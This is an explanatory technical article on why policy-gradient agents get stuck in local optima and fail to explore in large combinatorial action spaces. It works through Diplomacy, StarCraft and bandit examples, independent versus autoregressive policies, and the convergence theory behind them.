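# Local optima and exploration failure in deep reinforcement learning over large combinatorial action spaces

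## What is a combinatorial action space, and how does a policy-gradient agent act in one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In chess, an action is a single move, usually chosen from fewer than a hundred. In other problems, an action combines many choices, such as an order for every unit in an army or every word of a written answer. The set of possible actions is then *combinatorial*, meaning that its size grows exponentially with the number of choices.

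In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. On problems with large combinatorial action spaces, the agent often finds a passable action, comes to pick it almost every time, and stops improving even though much better actions exist. Researchers call this a local optimum or a failure of exploration. Both terms have exact meanings, which depend on how the agent chooses actions and how it learns.

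### Orders for several units

The board game Diplomacy has a combinatorial action space. Seven players compete for a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write one order for each of their units, then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit may hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province at a time.

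*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives a small example. France has units in Paris and Marseilles and wants Burgundy. If the unit in Paris moves there while a German unit moves in from Munich, neither enters. If France also orders the unit in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, it has two units against one and takes the province. The support order is useful only because the unit in Paris is ordered to Burgundy.

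In the language of reinforcement learning, the position on the board is the *state*, $s$. France's complete set of orders is a *joint action*, $a$, and the order to a single unit is a *sub-action*. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting: in Anthony and colleagues' training set-up, 1 for a win, a share of the supply centres for a draw, and otherwise nothing. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

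$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the agent plays joint action $a$ in state $s$. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ computes these probabilities. The agent samples its action from the policy, so it may act differently when it returns to the same state. In Diplomacy it has to vary its play, because opponents can exploit a player whose orders they can predict.

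### Counting joint actions

If a joint action has $n$ sub-actions and the $i$-th offers $m_i$ choices, the number of joint actions is the product $m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Diplomacy player has up to 17 units, with 26 valid orders each on average. A player with 17 units therefore has about $10^{24}$ joint actions, and the paper reports that the number is often more than $10^{20}$. At the opening, a player with three units and roughly ten orders for each has about a thousand. Anthony and colleagues give larger figures, $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ per turn, because they count the orders of all seven players together.

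Such counts overstate the variety of outcomes, because a great many joint actions lead to the same next position. For example, if Marseilles supports a move that Paris never makes, the support order has no effect. Useful combinations can still be very rare. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position from the two-player version of the game in which exactly two Austrian joint actions dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling finds one of them about once in a million tries.

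Real-time strategy games have action spaces of similar size. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al.) estimates that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, has about $10^{26}$ choices at each step. Each action specifies one of several hundred command types, any subset of the agent's units, a target, and the time of the next action. The choice of subset accounts for much of the total, since 50 units have about $10^{15}$ subsets.

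Even a single unit can have a large number of possible orders. In μRTS, a much simpler game, an order consists of a unit's location, a command type and several parameters. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) gives about 50 million combinations for the map it uses, though its own formula gives about 116 million for a 16×16 grid. Many of these combinations are invalid. *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of $30^{38}$, or about $10^{56}$, for a simulated dog with 38 joint controls and thirty settings for each.

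The same arithmetic applies to routes and texts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015) had an agent commit to a whole path across a grid, in which each step goes either down or right. Twenty steps give $2^{20}$ paths, just over a million. A delivery van can visit 20 customers in $20 \times 19 \times 18 \times \dots \times 1$ orders, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and the choices at each step depend on the stops already made.

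A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ is one of $V^n$ possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, that many implementations treat the entire answer as a single action.

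### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward. Take a single decision first. If joint action $a$ earns reward $R(a)$, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)$. Nobody can compute that sum over $10^{24}$ joint actions. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, or equivalently $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it puts the probability $\pi$ back in front of every term, which turns the sum into an average over the agent's own choices:

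$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(a)\big].$$

The agent can estimate the gradient by sampling joint actions and taking them. For each one, it computes the change in the weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results.

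A whole game works the same way. The probability of a game is a long product of the policy's probabilities and those of the environment. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not contain $\theta$. The agent needs no model of the rules. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action's term keeps only the return that follows:

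$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big].$$

(A strict derivation leaves a factor $\gamma^t$ in each term, but most implementations drop it.) Ronald Williams published this method as REINFORCE in 1992. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a general form of the result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), replacing the sampled $G_t$ with the true expected return of an action, $Q(s,a)$.

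The raw estimate is very noisy. Suppose that three sampled joint actions earn 10, 11 and 12. All three numbers are positive, so the update pushes all three probabilities up, and only the small differences between the pushes carry information. Subtracting 11 from each gives −1, 0 and +1, and now the update lowers the worst and raises the best. The number subtracted is a *baseline*, $b(s)$. It may depend on the state but not on the action, and then it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

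$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The usual baseline is the *value* $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, which a second network estimates. The difference that remains is the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

or how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same state. In practice the agent uses an estimate $\hat A_t$, in the simplest case $G_t - V(s_t)$.

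A further difficulty is that the formula holds only for actions sampled from the current policy. After one step of learning the policy has changed, and the batch of games is strictly out of date. Playing new games for every step is expensive, and taking many steps on an old batch often wrecks the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is a widely used compromise. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each sampled action and maximises

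$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Take an action that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective rises as its probability grows to 0.12, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For an action with a negative advantage the gain ends at 0.08. The minimum keeps the full penalty whenever the policy has moved the wrong way.

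Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy past the limit but does not bound the change itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out.

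For a joint action, $\rho_t$ is the ratio for the whole combination. If the policy samples 17 orders separately, $\rho_t$ is the product of the 17 orders' ratios, so it reaches the limit of 1.2 when the probability of every order rises by about 1.1%.

### Three ways to build the policy

None of this fixes how a network should produce $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ when $a$ has many parts. The most direct design has one output per joint action. A *softmax* turns the outputs $z_a$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

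$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b}}.$$

This flat policy can represent any distribution over joint actions. It works for three traffic signals with 729 combined settings, a test problem in *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2025). For a 17-unit Diplomacy army, it would need about $10^{24}$ outputs, which is too many to implement.

An *independent-heads* policy gives every sub-action its own small softmax, or head, and samples them all separately:

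$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The same army now needs 17 × 26 = 442 outputs, but the heads cannot coordinate their random choices. Suppose France has two equally good plans for Burgundy: Paris moves with support from Marseilles, or Marseilles moves with support from Paris. To stay unpredictable, France wants to play each plan half the time. Independent heads can make each unit equally likely to move or support, but then each plan comes up only a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time both units move and bounce off each other, and in the remaining quarter both support a move that nobody makes.

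The SAINT paper describes the limitation broadly, as an inability to represent interactions between sub-actions. Independent heads can still represent any single joint action if each head puts all its probability on one sub-action. A single agent that sees the full state always has an optimal deterministic policy, so independent heads can represent an optimal policy. However, they cannot represent most probability distributions over joint actions, and an agent that is still learning acts stochastically.

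An *autoregressive* policy samples the sub-actions one after another and conditions each on those already chosen:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive policy solves France's problem by picking an order for Paris at random, then giving Marseilles an order that fits. By the chain rule of probability, a flexible enough network can represent any joint distribution this way, choosing the sub-actions in any sequence. A route-builder can also rule out customers it has already visited, which independent heads cannot do. AlphaStar, Anthony and colleagues' Diplomacy agent, and language models all use autoregressive policies.

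The network has to run through the sub-actions in sequence, and *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) lists added learning variance and slower decisions among the drawbacks. The designer must also choose an order for the sub-actions, and Landers and colleagues argue in the SAINT paper that a poor one hampers learning. Even a poor order, however, does not restrict what an ideal network could represent.

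Real systems mix the designs. Huang and colleagues built two μRTS agents. In one, the network issues orders for every map cell in a single pass. In the other, it handles one unit at a time and simulates the effect of each order before choosing the next, but it still treats the components of each order (type, direction, target) as independent of one another.

Whichever factored form the designer picks, the probability of a joint action is the product of its sub-action probabilities, so it shrinks fast when many of them are below one. If a task needs twenty correct sub-actions and the policy gets each right with probability 0.8, the joint action is correct with probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, or about once in 87 attempts. To get the joint action right half the time, the policy would need to get each sub-action right about 96.6% of the time.

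### Terms for spread, shortfall and getting stuck

*Entropy* measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are in a given state:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

A policy's entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For one unit with 26 orders, the maximum is $\log 26 \approx 3.26$, using natural logarithms. With independent heads, the entropy of the joint action is the sum of the heads' entropies, so 17 such units can reach about 55. The entropy of an autoregressive policy is harder to compute because the entropy of each later choice depends on the earlier ones, so implementations usually estimate the total from samples.

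The *optimality gap* is the percentage by which a solution is worse than the best known one. If the best known route is 100 km long and the agent's is 105 km, the gap is 5%. The best known solution may not be the best possible, so a gap of zero does not prove that the route is optimal.

A *local optimum* is a policy that every small change makes worse although a distant policy is better. Two French units are enough to produce one. Let the reward be 1 if both hold, 3 if Paris moves with support from Marseilles, and 0 if only one of them does its part. If Paris moves with probability $p$ and Marseilles independently supports with probability $q$, the expected reward is

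$$J = 3pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

When both units always hold, $J = 1$. Raising both probabilities to 0.1 lowers $J$ to 0.84, and if the two rise together, $J$ does not return to 1 until they reach 0.5. The best policy, $p = q = 1$, earns 3. Policy-gradient methods often end in a local optimum, and *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* (2018) calls this well known. Sutton and colleagues' convergence theorem is consistent with it. They describe their method as reaching a locally optimal policy, but the theorem proves only the weaker result that the gradient tends to zero.

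A *plateau* is a region where the gradient is almost zero but the policy is not at a local or global optimum. Learning there is very slow, but enough further training will bring the agent out. A plateau and a local optimum can look identical on a chart of reward against training time.

*Premature convergence* is the observation that training has stopped improving at a level below what another method reaches on the same problem. Recognizing it requires a better method for comparison, so an agent stuck at a mediocre policy will look successful if no other method has yet done better.

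## Can an agent get stuck even when it knows the exact gradient?

Yes, and the examples are small enough to check by hand. An agent normally estimates its gradient from sampled actions, and errors in the estimate cause separate problems. If it instead computed the exact gradient by weighting every joint action by its true probability, a policy with a separate score for every joint action would eventually reach the best one, though this might take a very long time. A policy with independent heads may still settle on a mediocre joint action and stay there.

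### The shape of the objective

Gradient ascent climbs. If the function it climbs is *concave*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph, then every peak is the highest peak and the climber cannot go wrong. Expected reward is not concave, even for a single decision, as Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, point out. Two actions are enough to see it. Let one pay 1 and the other 0, and let $x$ be the first action's score minus the second's. The softmax gives

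$$J(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

an S-shaped curve that bends upward wherever $x$ is negative. It has no false peak, however, and ascent from any starting point heads for 1. The lack of concavity takes away the textbook guarantee but does not show that traps exist.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left has a cost of 1 per period, staying on the right has no cost, and moving either way has a cost of 2. With a discount factor above 1/2, the agent should go right and stay there. The policy has one parameter, the probability $\theta$ of choosing right, which applies in both states. Setting $\theta = 1$ gives the best policy. But when $\theta$ is near 0, an agent that steps right incurs a cost of 2 and then almost certainly incurs another 2 by moving back. Raising $\theta$ slightly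 adds more of these round trips, so a gradient method pushes $\theta$ down to 0.

Their main theorem gives conditions that rule out such traps. First, for any policy the agent can represent, it must also be able to represent the improved policy that picks the best action in each state, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards. The example violates this condition because, when $\theta$ is near 0, the best immediate choice is left on the left and right on the right, and one shared number cannot express both. Second, the one-step improvement problem must have no suboptimal *stationary points*, which are points where the gradient gives no direction of improvement. If both conditions hold, along with some smoothness and a starting distribution that covers every state an optimal policy visits, every stationary point of the full problem is optimal.

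### What the convergence theorems require

A table that stores a free probability for each action in each state meets these conditions. The softmax adds a complication, because an action becomes certain only when its score runs off to infinity, and the gradient fades near every almost-certain policy, good or bad. For a softmax table, with one score $\theta(s,a)$ per action and state, the gradient is

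$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a \mid s)\; A(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in state $s$. A score stops, or nearly stops, moving if the agent never visits the state, if it almost never plays the action, or if the action is exactly as good as the policy's average. An action that would beat the average can therefore go unlearned simply because the agent hardly ever plays it or never reaches the state.

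Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent nevertheless converges to the optimal value in every state. Their theorem requires a finite table with a separate score for each action in each state, exact gradients, a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ with rewards between 0 and 1, and a starting distribution that gives every state a positive probability. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because a Diplomacy agent would have to start some of its training games from each position that can arise on the board.

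Two small problems in *Policy Gradient with Tree Search* (Koren, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) show why the requirement matters. The first is a ladder of five states in which only the action "right" in the last state gives a reward. An agent that always starts in the first state and always plays "left" has a gradient of exactly zero. This policy is on a plateau, since no change makes it worse, although the paper calls it a local maximum. When training starts from all five states equally often, gradient ascent finds the reward, though progress is slow at first.

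The second, the tightrope, does trap the agent. From the first state, the agent can stay off the rope for a reward of 0 or step onto it, where its next choice earns either +1 or −10. If it steps on with probability $p_0$ and then chooses correctly with probability $p_1$, its expected reward, ignoring discounting, is $p_0(11p_1 - 10)$. Stepping on is worthwhile only if $p_1$ exceeds $10/11$, but an agent that never steps on never practises the second choice. Starting some attempts on the rope solves this. From the first state, the agent still avoids the rope until it has learned the second choice, then begins to step on.

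Koren and colleagues adjust probabilities directly, so a probability can be exactly zero. A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but its gradient may still be too small to be useful. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of $H+2$ states with the reward at the far end, for a policy that picks the correct one of four actions less than a quarter of the time. The gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, and many of the higher derivatives are just as small. For $H = 100$, this bound is about $10^{-12}$, while the policy's value is more than 12 below the best possible.

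Agarwal and colleagues left open whether convergence requires a starting distribution that covers every state. Mei and colleagues replied with a limited counterexample, a set of separate one-state problems in which the starting distribution leaves out one state, so the agent never reaches that state and cannot learn about it. They left the question open for problems that cannot be split into separate problems like this.

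All of these theorems are about tabular policies, whereas a neural network shares its weights among states and actions. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) extends the theory to scores that are linear in a set of features, which is still far from a deep network. The result also requires that the objective reward entropy and that the features can express the values.

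### How long "eventually" can be

For a single decision among $K$ actions, Mei and colleagues proved that a softmax policy that starts uniform is within $5K^2/t$ of the best reward after $t$ steps. With four actions, the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 8,000 steps. With the $10^{24}$ joint actions of a large Diplomacy army, the bound guarantees this only after $5 \times 10^{50}$ steps. This is only an upper bound, but some dependence on $K$ is unavoidable. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, the good action's score rises at first by only about $1/K$ times the learning rate per step, so its probability takes roughly $K$ steps to change noticeably.

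The starting point also matters. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, it needed more than 7,000. In the second run, the 0.9 action started out more likely than the best action and became dominant first. By then the best action had a tiny probability and a reward only 0.1 above the average. Its gradient is the product of those two numbers, so it was very small.

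Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how badly such delays can compound. They constructed a problem with at most three actions per state. Training starts from every state with equal probability, the initial policy is uniform, and the gradient is exact. Softmax ascent with step size $\eta$ still needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

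steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and the best policy earns close to 1 from most states. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many future steps matter to the agent, and the exponent itself grows exponentially with it.

The problem is a chain of states with a reward close to 1 at the bottom. In each state, the correct action leads towards the bottom but gives no immediate reward, while two decoy actions each give about 0.5 immediately. Until the policy has learned to move down the chain from the states below, the correct action has a lower value than a decoy, and gradient ascent rightly makes it less likely. Suppose the policy takes $t$ steps to learn the correct action two states down. By then the probability of the correct action in the current state has fallen to about $1/t$. The second decoy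 then becomes better than the first and replaces it, which lowers that probability further, to about $1/t^{1.5}$. The correct action recovers at a speed proportional to its own probability, so recovery takes on the order of $t^{1.5}$ steps.

Ignoring constants, a first delay of 1,000 steps grows to about 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion. This does not contradict Mei and colleagues' rate for problems with many states, because their bound divides by the square of the lowest probability that a correct action has during training, and that probability becomes tiny in the chain.

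The chain is a worst case built to be hard for one particular update rule. The *natural policy gradient* rescales the update so that each score changes in proportion to the action's advantage alone, without the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$ that makes recovery so slow. Li and colleagues count PPO among its practical relatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. For $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 12,500 steps. This guarantee assumes that the agent knows the advantage of every action, including those it almost never takes.

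### A trap made by independent heads

So far every action has had its own score. Now let an action have two parts, each of which is A or B. If both parts are A the reward is 1, if both are B it is 0.6, and a mismatch pays nothing. Two independent heads choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$J = pq + 0.6(1-p)(1-q).$$

If the first head picks A, it earns $q$ on average. If it picks B, it earns $0.6(1-q)$. The slope is the difference,

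$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 1.6q - 0.6,$$

so $p$ rises only if $q$ is above 0.375, and the same holds with the letters swapped. Start both at 0.3. Choosing A earns either head 0.3 and choosing B earns 0.42, so both probabilities fall. Each fall gives the other head more reason to choose B, and the policy ends at both B with a reward of 0.6.

Rewriting the formula shows why it never gets out:

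$$J = 0.375 + 1.6\,(p - 0.375)(q - 0.375).$$

The reward is above 0.375 only when $p$ and $q$ are both below 0.375 or both above it. To get from "both below" to "both above", the policy must pass through rewards of 0.375 or less. Small steps along the exact gradient never lower the reward, so a policy that starts with both below 0.375 stays there.

Independent heads meet one of Bhandari and Russo's conditions but fail the other. They can represent every single joint action, so an improved policy is always available to them, which was not true of the agent with one number for two states. But even the one-step problem has a bad stationary point, where both heads choose B. The natural gradient does not help here, because it changes how fast each head moves but not the direction.

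The trap widens as the number of parts grows. Suppose that all $n$ heads start with the same probability $p$ of choosing A, and that only all-A and all-B give a reward, of 1 and 0.6 respectively. A head then gains from choosing A only if $p^{n-1}$ exceeds $0.6(1-p)^{n-1}$. For 17 parts, $p$ must be above about 0.492. If all-B gave only 0.1, the threshold would still be about 0.464. With many parts, a slight initial bias toward B can therefore outweigh a tenfold difference in reward.

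### The same start with other policies

If each of the four joint actions has its own score and the probabilities start at the same values (0.09 for AA, 0.49 for BB and 0.21 for each mismatch), the initial average reward is 0.384. BB's score at first rises about twice as fast as AA's because BB is much more likely. But AA's reward is above the average under any policy that doesn't always choose AA, so its score rises at every step. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of BB climbs to nearly 0.8. Around step 20, the average reward passes 0.6, which makes BB worse than average, and its score starts to fall. The average reward passes 0.9 in under 50 steps.

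An autoregressive policy chooses the first part with probability $p$ of A and then has two separate probabilities for the second part: $q_A$ of choosing A after an A, and $q_B$ of choosing A after a B. The reward is

$$J = p\,q_A + 0.6(1-p)(1-q_B).$$

With all three at 0.3, the joint probabilities are the same as before. The first part again earns 0.3 from A and 0.42 from B, so $p$ starts to fall. The difference is that in the second part, only another A earns a reward after an A. This makes $q_A$ rise at every step, whatever happens after a B. Once $q_A$ passes 0.6, A is certainly the better first choice, and $p$ rises.

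That would be no use if $p$ vanished first. The gradients for the scores behind $p$ and $q_A$ are

$$p(1-p)\,\big[q_A - 0.6(1-q_B)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad p\,q_A(1-q_A).$$

Both contain the factor $p$. As A becomes rare, the second part learns more slowly what to do after it, but $p$ also falls more slowly, and in the ratio of the two speeds the factor cancels. The total fall in the score behind $p$ before $q_A$ reaches 0.6 is therefore limited, to at most

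$$\int_{0.3}^{0.6} \frac{0.6 - q}{q^2(1-q)^2}\,dq \approx 0.82,$$

which keeps $p$ above 0.15. In a step-by-step calculation with a learning rate of 1, $p$ bottoms out at about 0.255 near step 15, and the reward passes 0.9 near step 70.

The delay grows quickly from a worse start. When all three probabilities start at 0.1, $p$ falls to about 0.001, and the escape takes roughly ten thousand steps. The reward stays near 0.6 for most of that run, as it does for the trapped agent. The escape also depends on a gradient that includes the effect of an action taken once in a thousand tries, which an agent learning from small samples does not have.

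Agarwal and colleagues' theorem does not cover this escape because it assumes that training can start in any state. If each partly chosen action counts as a state, training always starts from the empty one. The escape follows from the calculation above, which would have to be redone for another reward table.

### Relative overgeneralisation

A single agent with independent heads behaves like a team in cooperative multi-agent learning, where several agents share one reward and each learns its own policy. Researchers in that field call the same problem *relative overgeneralisation*. *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as agents drifting towards locally optimal actions and so failing to coordinate. Each agent judges an action by how well it does on average against its partners' current behaviour, so an action that does tolerably with most partners beats one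 that is excellent with the right partner and disastrous with the others.

The standard illustration is the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two players each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown:

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b | Player 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Player 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

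Against a partner who chooses at random, player 1 averages −6.3 from a, −5.7 from b and 1.7 from c. Player 2 also does best with c, so both players move toward c, where the shared reward is 5. Player 1 then switches to b, which raises the reward to 6, and player 2 does the same, which raises it to 7. If either player alone then switches to a, the reward drops to −30, so the pair never reaches the 11 they would get by both choosing a.

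Independent policies do not always fail. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which two players earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. They proved that policy gradient with a separate policy for each player can learn an optimal solution. Swapping the names of one player's actions turns this game into the two-part example with both payoffs set to 1. The two peaks are equally high, so it does not matter which one the players climb.

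Independent policies cannot mix the two solutions without sometimes failing. Fu and colleagues extended the game to $n$ players with $n$ actions each, who earn a reward only if all their choices differ. An optimal independent policy must have zero entropy, because any randomness risks two players choosing the same action. An autoregressive policy can choose uniformly among all $n!$ solutions. In their four-player experiment, 24 of the 256 joint actions earned the reward. Independent policies always converged to just one of these, while the autoregressive policy covered all 24.

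Giving every player the same policy is a tighter restriction. If two players each choose the first action with probability $\alpha$, they choose different actions with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is never above one half. Gupta and colleagues similarly calculate that when exactly two of five agents must act, the best success rate is 0.3456. Their calculation assumes that all five agents act with the same probability, though they present the result as a limit on independent policies in general. If each agent has its own probability, two can always act and three never, and the team succeeds every time.

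Fu and colleagues also report that, with the extra training techniques they used, autoregressive policies converged more slowly than independent ones, particularly in games with many agents. They recommend autoregressive policies mainly when the highest final reward is not the only goal.

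## Why does learning from its own samples lock an agent into a mediocre choice?

An agent that learns from its own samples gets information only about the actions its policy chooses. If an early batch happens to favour a mediocre action, the update makes that action more likely. The next batch then contains more of that action and fewer better ones. The exact gradient includes every action at every step, weighted by its probability, but a sampled gradient leaves out any action the agent did not take.

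Researchers usually study this loop in *bandit* problems, named after slot machines. A bandit has one state and a set of actions, called arms, each with its own average reward. A joint action counts as one arm, whether it is a set of orders or a language model's whole answer. With one score $\theta(a)$ per arm and learning rate $\eta$, an agent that takes arm $a_t$ and receives reward $R_t$ changes its scores by

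$$\theta(a_t) \mathrel{+}= \eta\,(1-\pi(a_t))\,R_t, \qquad \theta(a) \mathrel{-}= \eta\,\pi(a)\,R_t \ \text{ for every other arm } a.$$

Any positive reward raises the probability of the arm just taken and lowers the probability of all the others, including better ones. These updates equal the exact gradient when averaged over all the draws the agent might make, but a training run is a single sequence of draws, and each draw changes the odds of the next.

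### The odds of never trying the best action

Suppose a task has ten sub-actions and gives a reward only if all ten are right, and the policy independently gets each one right with probability 0.1. The policy then samples the correct joint action once in ten billion tries on average. With a million samples per batch, the agent can expect one success in 10,000 batches, and the chance of having had none by then is still about $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

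The exact gradient in this example is tiny but points the right way. The sampled gradient has the same average, but it is zero on almost every try and large about once in ten billion tries. Until the agent samples one of those large gradients, it has no evidence that a good joint action exists.

Partial credit makes learning much easier. If each correct sub-action earned a tenth of the reward, a batch of a million samples would contain about 100,000 correct examples of each, and the agent could learn them one by one. If pairs of correct sub-actions earned some reward, any given pair would appear in one sample in a hundred. The difficulty of learning depends on the size of the smallest combination of sub-actions that earns more than the agent's current average reward.

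A mediocre alternative makes the best joint action even harder to find. Suppose another joint action gives half the reward and requires a different choice for each of the ten sub-actions. As the agent learns it, the probabilities of the right choices fall. If each drops from 0.1 to 0.05, the best joint action becomes 1,024 times rarer, and the agent needs about ten million batches of a million samples to expect to sample it once. When the agent chooses sub-actions in sequence, it never samples the right continuation once it stops choosing the right first sub-action.

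Whether the agent ever finds the best joint action depends on how fast that action's probability falls. If the probability halves with every batch, the expected number of times the agent samples the action over unlimited training is 0.0002. If the probability falls in proportion to one over the batch number, the expected number grows without limit, but only logarithmically, reaching 0.0014 after a million batches and 1 after roughly $e^{10{,}000}$ batches.

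### Two arms, one of them always better

The loop can trap an agent even when the better action starts out likely. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, used a bandit in which one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. The policy has a single score $\theta$ and picks the better arm with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, which in its sampled form divides each update by the probability of the arm taken. With step size $\alpha$ and baseline $b$, the score changes by

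$$+\alpha\,\frac{1-b}{p}\ \text{ after the better arm}, \qquad +\alpha\,\frac{b}{1-p}\ \text{ after the worse one}.$$

The two changes, weighted by their probabilities, average $+\alpha$ for any baseline, so the policy improves on average. Chung and colleagues set the baseline to −1, so the worse arm's reward of 0 is 1 above the baseline, and each draw of that arm lowers $\theta$ by at least $\alpha$. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse arm.

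The numbers are easy to follow by hand. Take a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start. One draw of the worse arm lowers $p$ from 0.50 to 0.27, a second lowers it to 0.16 and a third to 0.09. The chance that the agent draws the worse arm every time, forever, is

$$0.50 \times 0.73 \times 0.84 \times 0.91 \times \dots \approx 0.24.$$

The factors approach 1 so quickly that their infinite product stays above zero. Chung and colleagues proved this for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size.

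A baseline of −1 is an odd choice here, and any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents the failure because both updates then raise $\theta$. Textbooks recommend baselines because they reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, which suggests choosing the one that reduces it most. Their second bandit experiment tests that advice on three arms that give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, with a starting policy that picks them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%.

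Chung and colleagues computed the minimum-variance baseline at every step and also tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which have the same variance as each other. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline. Every plotted run with the higher baseline reached the best arm, and so did every run that used the value as the baseline, though more slowly. The starting point matters too, since the minimum-variance baseline did very well from a uniform policy.

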